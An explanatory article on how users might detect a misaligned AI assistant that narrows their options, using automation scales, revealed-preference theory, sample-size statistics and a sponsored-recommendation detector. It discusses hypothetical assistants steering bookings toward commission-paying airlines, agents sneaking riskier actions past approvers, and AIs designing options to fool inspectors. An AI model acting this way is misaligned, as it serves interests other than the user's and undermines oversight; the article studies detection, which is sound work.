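# Can users notice misalignment when an AI assistant narrows their options?

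## What changes when an assistant stops listing options and starts choosing?

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language or carries them out through other software. People use assistants to find products and services, such as hotels, vacuum cleaners and health plans, and increasingly to choose among them. An assistant can list the options, recommend one, or choose one and act on it. As the assistant takes over more of the decision, the user sees less of the alternatives and may find it harder to notice choices that serve something other than the user's interests. Engineers who study automation have worked on related problems since the 1970s, when they were studying autopilots and underwater robots.

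For example, a traveller might use an assistant to book a flight from London to Lisbon on a Friday in May. Airlines sell ten fares for that day.

At first the assistant shows all ten flights, with price, airline, departure time and stops. This is a *menu*, the set of options the user sees, whoever drew it up. The traveller can weigh the £95 flight, which leaves at 5.50 in the morning, against the £140 one, which leaves at a more convenient time. The traveller misses only what the assistant failed to collect.

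Next the assistant shows three fares, a *shortlist*, and leaves out the other seven without saying why. The traveller can still compare fares, but only those three. If the cheapest of them costs £140, the traveller can't tell from the screen that a £95 fare exists.

When the assistant chooses, it shows the traveller one fare, a *single pick*, to accept or reject. The traveller knows that other flights exist but would have to search for them, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

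Finally, the assistant books without being asked. It finds a wedding invitation in the traveller's email, works out the dates and buys a ticket. This is an *unasked action*, a choice the assistant makes and carries out without anyone requesting or approving it. The traveller sees a confirmation, but not the nine other fares or alternatives such as taking the train, waiting a fortnight for the price to fall, or skipping the wedding. These are all *untaken options*, things the assistant could have chosen but didn't.

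The assistant's ranking of the ten flights may be the same at every step. Suppose it places one airline a little too high because that airline pays a commission. On the full list this has almost no effect on the traveller, since at worst a flight appears higher on the page than it should. Once the assistant does the booking, the same bias determines which flight the traveller takes. The ranking has more influence over the outcome at each step that shows the traveller fewer alternatives.

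### Scales of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied how people control underwater vehicles remotely, published a ten-level scale of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale in roughly the form below. The right-hand column shows where the flight assistant falls on the scale.

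| Level | What the computer does | The flight assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | The traveller searches alone |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of alternatives | Ten fares |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Three fares |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | One fare, which the traveller then books |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | One fare, which the assistant books after a yes |
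| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The assistant books at six o'clock unless the traveller objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | An unasked booking, with a confirmation |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | An unasked booking that the traveller learns of by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | An unasked booking that the traveller may never hear of |
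| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The same, with no way to object |

The single pick covers levels 4 and 5, and the unasked booking in the example is at level 7. Level 6 is a borderline case because silence counts as approval. Levels 2 to 5 differ in what the human sees before the decision, while levels 7 and up differ in what the human learns afterwards. The scale doesn't cover whose interests the machine serves, which is understandable because it was designed for underwater robots, where airline commissions don't arise.

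The ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting, so Parasuraman and colleagues set them within a wider model of four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. Each function can run from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different extents. The *degree of automation* is how much of this whole chain the machine handles. Even at the first step, when the traveller sees ten fares on the screen, the assistant has already done the searching and sorting, and it may have picked those ten from hundreds.

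Shneiderman (2020) treats human control and automation as two separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a designer can aim for a high level of both. A flight assistant designed this way might search every airline and rank the results by itself, but let the traveller adjust how much a layover counts and see the ranking change. If Shneiderman is right, users can delegate this work and still see how the assistant chooses among the options.

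A more recent scale, from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), sorts agents (assistants that can take actions as well as answer) by the role the user keeps. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work. A *consultant* supplies preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it cannot continue alone or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

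The ten-fare list fits the operator level, and the three-fare list loosely fits the consultant level. The single pick fits the approver level. Feng and colleagues describe an agent at this level that chooses a format for a report and asks the user only to confirm it, where a less autonomous agent would have asked what the user needed from the report. Booking a fare without asking the traveller comes closest to the observer level, although a traveller who can still cancel has more power than an observer.

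The fit is loose because each level describes a whole working relationship, which contains many choices. The approver's agent in the paper chooses datasets and skips articles it cannot open, and it asks its user about little more than passwords and the final format. A flight assistant that asks its user to approve a ticket may likewise have decided alone which sites to search and how long a layover to accept. Feng and colleagues worry that users at this level may come to approve without reading, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually getting riskier actions past them. They leave both problems open. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user at every step.

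*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts them and adds that whether a human must approve an action does not affect whether it can be undone. A traveller may be better off with a refundable ticket that the assistant bought without asking than with a non-refundable one they approved in a hurry, provided they notice the problem before the refund period ends.

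### Assistants that already act

Technology companies are promoting agents as the successor to chatbots, which answer questions but do not act, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Meta released Muse, its personal agent, in the United States in September. Muse can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*. It keeps working after the person closes the app and makes suggestions unprompted. It checks with the person before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and keeps an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. Its purchases are at level 5 on the ten-level scale.

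OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also pay for things, though for now only for some American subscribers, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check on every purchase. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele does not list the options the agent didn't choose among the things the user reviews, and adds that the eventual goal is to give the agents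 more control.

Alexa for Shopping covers much of the range from listing options to choosing. Amazon describes an assistant that compares products side by side, adds items to the cart on a schedule for the customer to review, and can complete a purchase by itself when a price falls to a target. The scheduled cart leaves more room for misalignment than the automatic purchase, because the assistant can choose the products. If a customer asks for healthy children's snacks every month, the assistant picks the snacks, though the customer still has to check out. With an automatic purchase, the customer has already chosen the product, and the software decides only when to buy it. When that feature first appeared, under the assistant's earlier name, shoppers started from a particular product's page, named a price and ticked a box, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now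 automatically buy products for you*.

These descriptions come mostly from the companies themselves. They show what the assistants can do, but provide much less evidence about how often people let them do it or how closely people read the approval screen.

### What counts as misalignment

*Misalignment* here means a systematic difference between what the assistant's choices favour and what the user would want on reflection. *Steering* is misalignment that favours particular options, such as a sponsor's products, and the airline commission is an example. An assistant is also misaligned if it always saves £10 on the fare by adding a four-hour layover, for a traveller who would gladly pay to avoid it. Misalignment requires neither a sponsor nor any intent by the assistant or its maker.

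Three other things can look much the same from the traveller's seat.

- **Random error.** The assistant now and then misreads a departure time or misses a fare. These mistakes fall on all airlines alike, and over many bookings they favour nothing in particular.
- **A misunderstood request.** The traveller says "next Friday" and the assistant books the wrong one. A clearer request cures this. If the traveller explains three times that a cheap ticket has to include a suitcase, and the assistant goes on choosing fares without one, the difference has become systematic and counts as misalignment.
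- **A surprising choice.** The assistant picks a connection through Madrid over a direct flight because the direct one has a long record of cancellations. The traveller is taken aback, hears the reason and agrees. The words "on reflection" are in the definition for cases like this.

A lack of surprise is also poor evidence that the assistant chose in the user's interest. A traveller who has always flown with the airline that pays the commission will find nothing odd about another ticket from it.

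Since every real assistant makes mistakes, the comparison that matters is between a misaligned assistant and an aligned but imperfect one. *Detectability* is how reliably a user can tell the two apart. It has two sides. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of misaligned assistants that the user correctly suspects, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of aligned assistants that the user suspects wrongly. Somebody who distrusts every assistant scores a perfect *H* and has detected nothing, because *F* is perfect too. Psychologists often combine the two rates in a single measure:

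*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. When the two rates are equal, *d′* is zero. In an invented example, a traveller who suspects 60% of misaligned assistants and 10% of aligned ones has a *d′* of about 1.5. Suppose the traveller then reads a newspaper story about airline commissions, and the rates rise to 85% and 31%. *d′* is still about 1.5, because the traveller has become more suspicious but no better at telling misaligned assistants from aligned ones. False alarms also do harm, since a traveller who abandons a good assistant goes back to searching alone.

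### What noticing requires

To notice misalignment, a user must have evidence that would look different if the assistant were misaligned, pay attention to that evidence, and have their own standard to compare it with.

A confirmation that reads "London to Lisbon, Friday, 10.15, £140" is informative, but it doesn't help the user judge whether the assistant is aligned, because one that favours a sponsor could produce the same message. If the user also sees a nearly identical ticket at £120, they have a reason to question the choice. One such case is weak evidence, because an aligned assistant also makes mistakes, but a run of them in the same direction might be stronger. Showing the full list also limits the evidence in one way, because an assistant that merely displays ten fares has hardly chosen anything, so its leanings have had little chance to show.

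Researchers studying aviation and other closely supervised work first described two ways attention can fail. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. After forty good bookings, the traveller stops opening the list of other fares. *Automation bias* is following the system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. The traveller sees the pick, finds it plausible and never looks elsewhere. The two overlap, and some researchers treat them as aspects of a single phenomenon. Either can make even a complete audit trail like Muse's useless.

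The standard is the easiest of the three to overlook. A traveller who has compared fares for years knows roughly what Lisbon costs in May, and knows that they would pay £30 not to get up at four. Even a confirmation that lists no alternatives can look wrong to them. Someone choosing health insurance for the first time may have no such standard, and someone who has left every booking to an assistant for three years may have an outdated one. A standard can also come from the assistant itself. A traveller who thinks £140 is reasonable because the assistant said fares are high this week is using the assistant's own claim to judge its choice.

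## What can a user infer from an assistant's choices?

To compare an assistant's choices with their own standard, a user first has to work out what those choices favour. Economists have a similar problem because they can't observe people's preferences directly. They infer them from what a person picks and what the person could have picked instead, and call this *revealed preference*. A shopper who buys pears when the stall also sells apples at the same price has revealed a preference for pears. The method requires knowing which options were available, and an assistant that narrows the options hides some of them from the user.

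A "preference" in this sense is only a ranking that would produce the choices. An assistant can have one without wanting anything.

### Consistent choices

Suppose the assistant chooses from three of the flights to Lisbon: an early one at 5.50 for £95, a middle one at 8.30 for £120 and a late one at 10.15 for £140. It picks the late flight, so it seems to rank that flight above the other two, but the traveller can't tell from this pick how it ranks those two. If the traveller removes the late flight and the assistant then picks the middle one, the traveller has the whole ranking. Ranking ten flights this way would take nine picks.

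This reasoning assumes that all the assistant's picks follow a single ranking. The *weak axiom of revealed preference*, or WARP, tests that assumption. If the assistant picks *x* from a menu that includes *y*, it must never pick *y* from a menu that includes *x*. An assistant fails the test if it picks the late flight from all three, then picks the early flight over the late one once the middle one sells out, even though neither remaining flight has changed.

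An assistant can pass this consistency test and still be misaligned, for example by always picking the flight with the highest commission. An assistant can also fail for an innocent reason. Suppose it drops any flight when another on the menu leaves more than four hours later, then picks the cheapest of the rest. If earlier flights are cheaper, it may pick early over middle and middle over late, but late over early because the early flight leaves more than four hours before the late one. No ranking can produce this cycle of choices. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) works through a similar cycle among three options and finds that models of shortlisting or limited attention can explain it, while rational choice cannot. A traveller who hates early mornings and likes a bargain might be happy with this slightly odd rule.

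### Assistants that misread the menu

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) examines how much of this method still works when the assistant may misunderstand what is on the menu. In the paper's example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. The assistant interprets "economics" more broadly than the user does and recommends a paper from the *Annual Review of Political Science*. An assistant can also overlook options that are on the menu. In both cases, the user sees only the recommendation, not the options the assistant considered.

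The model splits each choice into two steps. An *interpretation operator*, *I*, turns the real menu *S* into the set *I*(*S*) that the assistant considers. The assistant then picks the option in *I*(*S*) that is highest in a fixed ranking. At first the model places only one restriction on *I*, called *monotonicity*, which requires that if *T* contains everything in *S*, then *I*(*T*) contains everything in *I*(*S*). For example, an assistant that considers the 8.30 flight when the menu is the morning's departures must also consider it when the menu is the whole day's.

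Monotonicity allows one kind of inference. Suppose the assistant picks the middle flight from a small menu, and the late flight from a larger menu that contains the small one. It considered the middle flight the first time, so it must have considered that flight the second time too, and therefore ranks late above middle. Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer can learn these comparisons, and whatever follows from chaining them together, but nothing else about the ranking. The traveller who removed the late flight and asked again therefore learns only that the assistant ranks late above middle, because it may never have considered the early flight.

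The observer can learn more by making stronger assumptions about how the assistant reads menus. Under *double monotonicity*, *I*(*T*) contains *I*(*S*) exactly when *T* contains *S*. The assistant can then err only by consistently mixing up labels, such as always taking one flight for another.

| How the assistant reads menus | Test its picks must pass | What an observer can learn |
|---|---|---|
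| Monotonically | The comparisons from nested menus never form a circle | Part of the ranking, and some of what the assistant considers |
| Doubly monotonically | No circles among pairs; an option picked from a large menu and from a small one inside it also wins on every menu in between; each one-option menu gets a different pick | The whole ranking and every mix-up, though the assistant may still recommend things that aren't on the menu |
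| Doubly monotonically, and reading its own interpretation again changes nothing | WARP | The whole ranking, and that the assistant reads menus correctly |
| It considers only options on the menu, but may overlook any of them | Every pick is on the menu | Nothing about the ranking |
| It considers only options on the menu, and reads monotonically | WARP | The whole ranking, and that the assistant reads menus correctly |

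The fourth row is probably the most worrying for an ordinary user. If an assistant chooses only from the listed flights but unpredictably overlooks some of them, it could produce any pattern of picks under any ranking, because it may have considered only the flight it picked.

Partial knowledge of the ranking can also conceal misalignment. Kops and Tsakas give an example in which the user ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z*, while the assistant's picks show only that it ranks *x* above *y*. Let *x* be the middle flight, *y* the late one and *z* the early one. An assistant behaves this way if it recommends the middle flight whenever that is on the menu, and the late flight otherwise. Three rankings fit:

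- middle, late, early, which is the traveller's own;
- middle, early, late;
- early, middle, late.

All three fit because the assistant may never consider the early flight, perhaps because it can't read that airline's listings.

All these recommendations suit the traveller. From any menu of two or three flights, the assistant picks the traveller's favourite. If the early flight is the only one on the menu, the assistant wrongly suggests the late one, which the traveller would prefer anyway. The assistant may still rank the early flight first. Kops and Tsakas point out that all of an assistant's recommendations can agree with the user's preferences while the assistant's underlying preferences differ. They also suggest that more training data would make a full solution possible by teaching the assistant to read menus correctly. In this example, an update that let the assistant read the missing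 listings would reveal its ranking by putting the traveller on the 5.50 flight.

### Overlapping menus

The tests in the table cover every possible menu. Three flights make seven menus and ten make 1,023, so no traveller will run the full test. A few repeated questions can still reveal something if the menus overlap.

When an assistant makes a series of single picks, the menus it chooses from hardly overlap. The assistant books a flight to Lisbon in May, a train to Leeds in June and a hotel in July. Each pick comes from a different menu, and the traveller sees none of them. The traveller can create overlap by asking which flight the assistant would book if its first choice sold out, or if that airline were excluded. Asking takes very little effort before a purchase. If the assistant has already acted without asking, the question is hypothetical, and its answer may not match what it would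 really have done.

Real assistants also vary from one request to the next, so a different pick may be due to chance. To account for this, Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models each choice as probabilistic. The assistant follows the user's preferences with probability α, called *compliance*, and otherwise follows its own. Whichever preferences it follows, it picks better options more often, but not always the best one.

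In one of the paper's examples, the assistant follows the user's ranking half the time and the exact opposite ranking the other half. Offered all three options, it picks each a third of the time, which looks like indifference. If the user removes their least favourite, the assistant picks their favourite 7 times in 15, or about 47% of the time. If its choices came from a single set of preferences, it would pick the remaining two equally often. The difference between 50% and 47% is evidence of the mixture of rankings, but a user would need to see a very large number of choices to notice it.

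Suleymanov shows how an observer who has both the assistant's choices and the user's own choices can recover the compliance and both sets of preferences, as long as the assistant's choices differ from the user's. With only the assistant's choices and at least four options, the observer can usually recover the two sets of preferences but can't tell which belongs to the user. That would be a serious problem for a regulator reading logs, but a user who knows their own preferences could recognize which set is theirs.

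However many choices a user observes, they cannot tell whether an assistant shares their preferences or has quite different ones and defers completely, because both assistants make the same choices. The difference matters if the deference weakens, since a small drop in compliance does little harm when the assistant shares the user's preferences but may do a lot when it does not.

### What the assistant learns about the user

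Narrowing the options also reduces the evidence that flows the other way. An assistant learns what a user wants partly from what the user picks, and it can become misaligned if it learns badly. A standard model of how people choose is

*P*(*c* from *C*) = exp(*b* *u*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*b* *u*(*c′*))

Here *C* is the menu, *u*(*c*) is how much the user values option *c*, and the sum runs over every option *c′* on the menu. The number *b* measures how reliably the user picks better options. The user picks at random when *b* is 0 and almost always picks the best option when *b* is high. If *b* is 1, a traveller who values three flights at 2, 1 and 0 picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The assistant infers the user's values from the user's picks, giving more weight to values that would have made those picks likely.

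The number of options limits how much a single choice can reveal. A choice among *k* options conveys at most log₂ *k* bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The limit is 3.32 bits for a choice among ten fares, 1.58 for three, and 1 for accepting or rejecting a single option. The user gets no information from an action the assistant never shows them.

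These are upper limits. A traveller who accepts 95% of single picks conveys only about 0.29 bits each time, because the assistant can usually predict the answer. Even at the limit, ten accept-or-reject answers carry about as much information as three choices from the full list. If the assistant understands language, a traveller can convey far more than a bare no by typing "too early, and I need a suitcase", but has little reason to type anything after tapping "approve".

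Menu size also affects what a company can learn from many users together. MIT News reported in June 2026 on research showing that choices between two items can't reveal correlations in people's preferences. Suppose half of all travellers rank three flights early, middle, late, and the other half rank them in reverse. Offered any two of the flights, travellers would split evenly, just as they would if all six possible rankings were equally common. The company could distinguish these cases only by offering all three flights, because nobody would pick the middle flight in the first case, while a third of travellers would in the second.

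The assistant can also be wrong about which options the user was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts, in flashy packaging, and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

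They tested such errors in simulations. A simulated human showed a robot a route across a small grid containing lava and a goal, and the robot inferred the human's values from that route while assuming the wrong set of possible routes. They then measured *regret*, or how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right set. Median regret was zero for every type of error, so the mistake often made no difference.

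When the best route was open to the human and the robot's only error was assuming too many alternatives, the error helped slightly, giving an average regret of −0.04. Assuming too few raised average regret by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is exactly zero if the human would choose the same route from either set and the two errors are equally likely.

The robot did worst when its assumed set included a best route that the human couldn't choose and left out some routes that the human could. Average regret was 2.06 in that case, compared with 0.23 when the set contained the unavailable best route and every route the human could choose. In extreme cases, the human's pick was the worst route in the robot's set, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large assumed set.

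The peanut problem could easily arise with a shortlist. For example, an assistant finds ten flights and shows a traveller three, leaving out one that costs £95, and the traveller takes one for £140. If the assistant records this as a choice from all ten, it will infer that the traveller doesn't mind paying more, and its next shortlist may be even more expensive. The mistake does no harm if the traveller would have chosen the £140 flight from the full list anyway. An assistant can usually avoid the crude form of this error because it has a record of what it displayed, although it has no record of which fares the traveller read.

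### A menu is also a choice

The assistant often draws up the menu, which the discussion so far has taken as given. If it shortlists three of ten fares for a traveller, it has picked one of 120 possible shortlists before the traveller chooses a fare. A menu from a misaligned assistant may therefore not protect the user much better than a single pick would.

People who worry about far more powerful AI systems have debated a version of this question since at least 2012. That year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Tools versus agents* quotes his distinction between agents and tools. An *agent* calculates which action would best achieve a goal and carries it out. A *tool* makes the same calculation but reports it in a readable form, including the likely effects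 along the way and other actions that would also score well. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* recounts his example of a tool, Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could but leaves the user free to ignore them.

Karnofsky's tool reports the runners-up, which tells the user more than a single pick would. If it gives the scores it really used, the user immediately gets the ranking that would otherwise take repeated questions to work out. *Tools versus agents* imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who saw both would reject the first. A misaligned choice of flight is much harder to spot, since it may cost £20 more than it should and still look reasonable.

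Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the institute the same year, argued that a system that only makes suggestions still has hidden problems. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, so even an honest list of runners-up contains only routes the search found. Someone also has to specify what the system's report should achieve, and if the goal is a good outcome, the system might tell the user something false that leads to one. Humans can't check some recommendations, such as a DNA sequence that supposedly codes for a cancer-curing protein.

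The argument about search applies equally to flights, but the one about checking applies less because a traveller can look up the price and departure time on the airline's website.

Yudkowsky also observed that most software never asks for approval, because asking is more trouble than it is worth. A car adjusts its fuel mix without consulting the driver. Muse and Dots still ask before they buy things, so their makers evidently think a purchase is worth the interruption for now. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists further problems with systems that only answer questions, including that their answers might manipulate users into asking easier questions. These arguments show that a menu is not a guaranteed safeguard, but Karnofsky's case for showing the alternatives still holds wherever the user can check some of them.

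Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes a different difficulty, which gets worse as a search gets more thorough. Armstrong imagines people choosing a future by searching possible worlds for one that looks good on inspection. A *siren world* is one that an AI has designed to fool the inspectors. Even without a designer, a wide enough search may turn up *marketing worlds*, which do very well on whatever the inspectors check and badly on the rest. Armstrong concludes that constrained or less thorough searches work better.

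Something similar could happen when a traveller approves flights by price and departure time. The best-looking of ten fares is probably a good one. Among fifty thousand combinations of airlines, airports and connections, the best-looking fare may cost £60 and leave at 10.15, but allow no luggage or refund and land at an airport two hours from Lisbon. If low prices were unrelated to the terms the traveller doesn't check, a wider search would simply find better bargains. But airlines do lower prices by removing luggage and refunds, so the worry is reasonable here. Armstrong shows only that options like this £60 fare can exist, not how often a search finds one.

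A misaligned assistant could exploit the same gap by surrounding its pick with fares that look worse. Extra fares won't help the user much if the assistant selects them all, but a fare the user finds independently helps more. A traveller who finds the £95 fare on the airline's site can ask the assistant to compare it with the £140 pick. If the assistant objects to the 5.50 start, the traveller can ask about the flight at 8.30.

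## How many decisions does it take to tell bias from error?

A single questionable choice, such as passing over the £95 flight, is only weak evidence of misalignment. The number of bookings a traveller needs to tell a misaligned assistant from one that makes ordinary mistakes depends largely on what they can see of each booking.

### Counting bookings

Factories have the same problem when they check whether a production line has got worse. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for how many items to inspect:

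*n* = (*z*α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

For the flight assistant, *n* is the number of bookings. The share of bookings that go wrong is *p*₀ with an aligned assistant and *p*₁ with a misaligned one. The other two symbols, *z*α and *z*β, set how often the traveller accepts being wrong. With *z*α = 1.645, the traveller wrongly suspects 5% of aligned assistants, because a normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5% of the time. With *z*β = 0.842, the traveller catches 80% of misaligned ones. Together these rates give a *d′* of about 2.5.

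The square roots reflect how much the share of bad bookings varies by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between *p*₀ and *p*₁, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of bookings needed.

In this invented example, the assistant steers 20% of bookings towards the airline that pays a commission. It shows the traveller only one flight per booking, and the traveller complains about 10% of ordinary flights and 60% of steered ones. Steering raises the overall complaint rate from 10% to 20%, and the traveller needs about 69 bookings to detect the change, which takes about seven years at ten flights a year. If the steered flights are nearly as good as the others, and the traveller complains about only 20% of them, the overall rate rises to 12%. Detecting that change takes about 1,470 bookings, or 147 years.

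A traveller who compares each pick with the alternatives does much better. Suppose they find a better flight 5% of the time when the assistant isn't steering, and every time when it is. Steering then raises the overall rate at which they find a better flight from 5% to 24%, and about 15 bookings are enough to tell bias from error.

| What the traveller records | Aligned assistant | Misaligned assistant | Bookings needed |
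|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, when steered flights are much worse | 10% | 20% | 69 |
| Complaints, when steered flights are nearly as good | 10% | 12% | 1,470 |
| Better alternatives, all recognised | 5% | 24% | 15 |
| Better alternatives, half of the steered ones recognised | 5% | 14% | 53 |

The figure of 15 is slightly too low. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which by one NIST criterion requires at least 100 bookings when *p*₀ is 5%. An exact binomial calculation gives 17 bookings if the traveller becomes suspicious at the third better flight, with a false-alarm rate just over 5%. Keeping the rate below 5% requires 22 bookings.

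That is still far fewer than 69, but this case assumes that the better flight is on the menu and that the traveller looks at it and recognises it as better. The last row of the table shows the result if they recognise only half of the better flights that the assistant passed over because of steering. If the assistant leaves the better flights off the menu, the traveller may find no more of them than with an aligned assistant, and further bookings won't help.

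The traveller also may not learn how every booking turned out. Someone who books for colleagues and hears back about one trip in four needs four times as many bookings, so 69 becomes 276. Even this assumes that the colleagues who report back had typical trips.

The traveller also has to know *p*₀, how often an aligned assistant goes wrong. A factory manager has years of records for this. A traveller without such records could compare the assistant with another one they trust, but the two-sample version of the formula then requires about 157 bookings with each to detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

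The traveller also doesn't know *p*₁ in advance. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) discusses this problem for people who test whether software leaks personal data. They often collect hundreds or thousands of times more samples than they need, because the right number depends on the size of an effect they haven't measured yet. A sequential test lets them stop once the evidence is strong enough, but its threshold has to allow for repeated checking. A traveller who checks after every trip, using a 5% threshold meant for a single check, will wrongly suspect more than 5% of aligned assistants.

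More data doesn't help if aligned and misaligned assistants would produce the same record. In that case *p*₁ equals *p*₀, and the formula divides by zero. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, describes two customers whose agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The hotel company can't tell from any number of such bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or transport. Gupta writes about what companies learn about customers, but the point also applies to what customers learn about assistants. They need a different record, such as one that includes the alternatives.

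### Bias and noise

Statisticians call the systematic part of an error *bias* and the random part *variance*. For many measures of error,

error = bias² + variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this kind of split in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how language models fail. On a multiple-choice question, a model that keeps picking the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks different answers each time has high variance. They generally asked each question at least 30 times to get stable estimates. They also needed to know the right answer, because bias is defined relative to a target.

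In the study, variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. If the same is true of booking assistants, their mistakes may be more erratic on a long task, such as planning a whole holiday, than on a simple fare search, which would make any bias harder to see. However, the frontier models in the study date from 2025, and its tasks had clear targets, which holiday planning usually lacks.

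Travellers can also repeat a request before they buy anything to see how much the assistant's answers vary, but repeated answers are less informative than the same number of separate bookings. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, points out that repeated answers about brands share the same prompt and model, so treating them as independent can produce false alarms. In simulations, five repeats detected a large difference between two sets of answers less than 20% of the time, and reaching 80% took 15 to 25 repeats. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, and the current version of the paper corrects results that came from synthetic data.

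Companies can also change a model or the way they run it without announcing a new version. Over the seven years it takes to make 69 bookings, the traveller would probably be testing several different assistants.

### Where the complaints fall

The traveller can also use which flights the complaints are about, not just how many there are. Suppose ten airlines share the ordinary bookings equally, and the traveller becomes suspicious once any one of them has three bad flights. With the same invented rates as before, 10% rising to 20%, this rule detects the steering 81% of the time within 33 bookings and keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%. The simple count needed 69 bookings. The new rule needs fewer because steering repeatedly produces bad flights on the same airline, which random mistakes rarely do.

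*Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a test that a group of users can run together. The paper asked whether users could detect advertisements disguised as ordinary recommendations in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products on sites such as Netflix. The test, BiAD (Binary feedback Anomaly Detector), only requires each user to report whether a recommendation suited them.

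Krishnasamy and colleagues define two kinds of recommender, neither of which shows a user the same item twice. An *objective* recommender estimates how much each user would like each item, with random errors that are independent across users and items. It then picks an item at random, giving higher-rated items at least as good a chance as lower-rated ones. A *biased* recommender has a small pool of ads. With probability γ it recommends one of these, and the rest of the time it can behave exactly like an objective recommender. It may also pick the ads that suit each user best.

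Average satisfaction is a poor way to tell a biased recommender from an objective one, because objective recommenders also make bad recommendations, partly by trying out random items to learn what people like. Suppose two recommenders each make eight recommendations to 100 users from a catalogue of 9,000 films. In 35% of recommendations, one picks a random film and the other picks one of eight ads. If users dislike nearly all the random films and all the ads, both produce about 280 bad recommendations out of 800. But the eight ads account for all of the second recommender's bad recommendations, while the eight most disliked films account for only about a dozen of the first's, because its random picks are scattered across the catalogue.

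BiAD looks for this concentration in four steps:

1. In each round, every user receives a recommendation and reports whether it suited them.
2. For each item, the test counts the users who have found it unsuitable so far.
3. In round *t*, the test adds up the *t* largest counts.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, the users conclude that the recommender is biased. Otherwise they go on to the next round, and stop after *Q* rounds.

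The number of items in step 3 grows because users don't know how many ads there are. By round eight, the test can cover a pool of eight ads.

The threshold comes from a limit on how often an objective recommender can show a user a bad item. If a user would like 250 films and the recommender's estimates are accurate, each of those films is at least as likely to be recommended as any film the user would dislike. A particular bad film therefore has at most about a 1 in 250 chance of being recommended in each round, and this limit rises slightly as the user gets through the good films. Over eight rounds, 100 users would together make at most 26 complaints on average about any eight films chosen in advance.

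But the test picks whichever eight films look worst instead of choosing them in advance, so the threshold has to be higher. For a catalogue of 9,259 films, the paper's formulas give a threshold of about 112 complaints, or 268 with an allowance for errors in the recommender's estimates. Both thresholds fall between the random recommender's dozen complaints and the biased recommender's 280.

### How reliable the test is

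Krishnasamy and colleagues prove that the chance that their test wrongly classifies an objective recommender as biased is at most 2*Q*/√*m*, where *Q* is the number of rounds and *m* is the number of items. This limit falls slowly as the catalogue grows. For 40 rounds, it is 83% with 9,259 films, and getting it down to 5% would take more than 2.5 million films. In simulations, however, the false alarm rate was close to zero.

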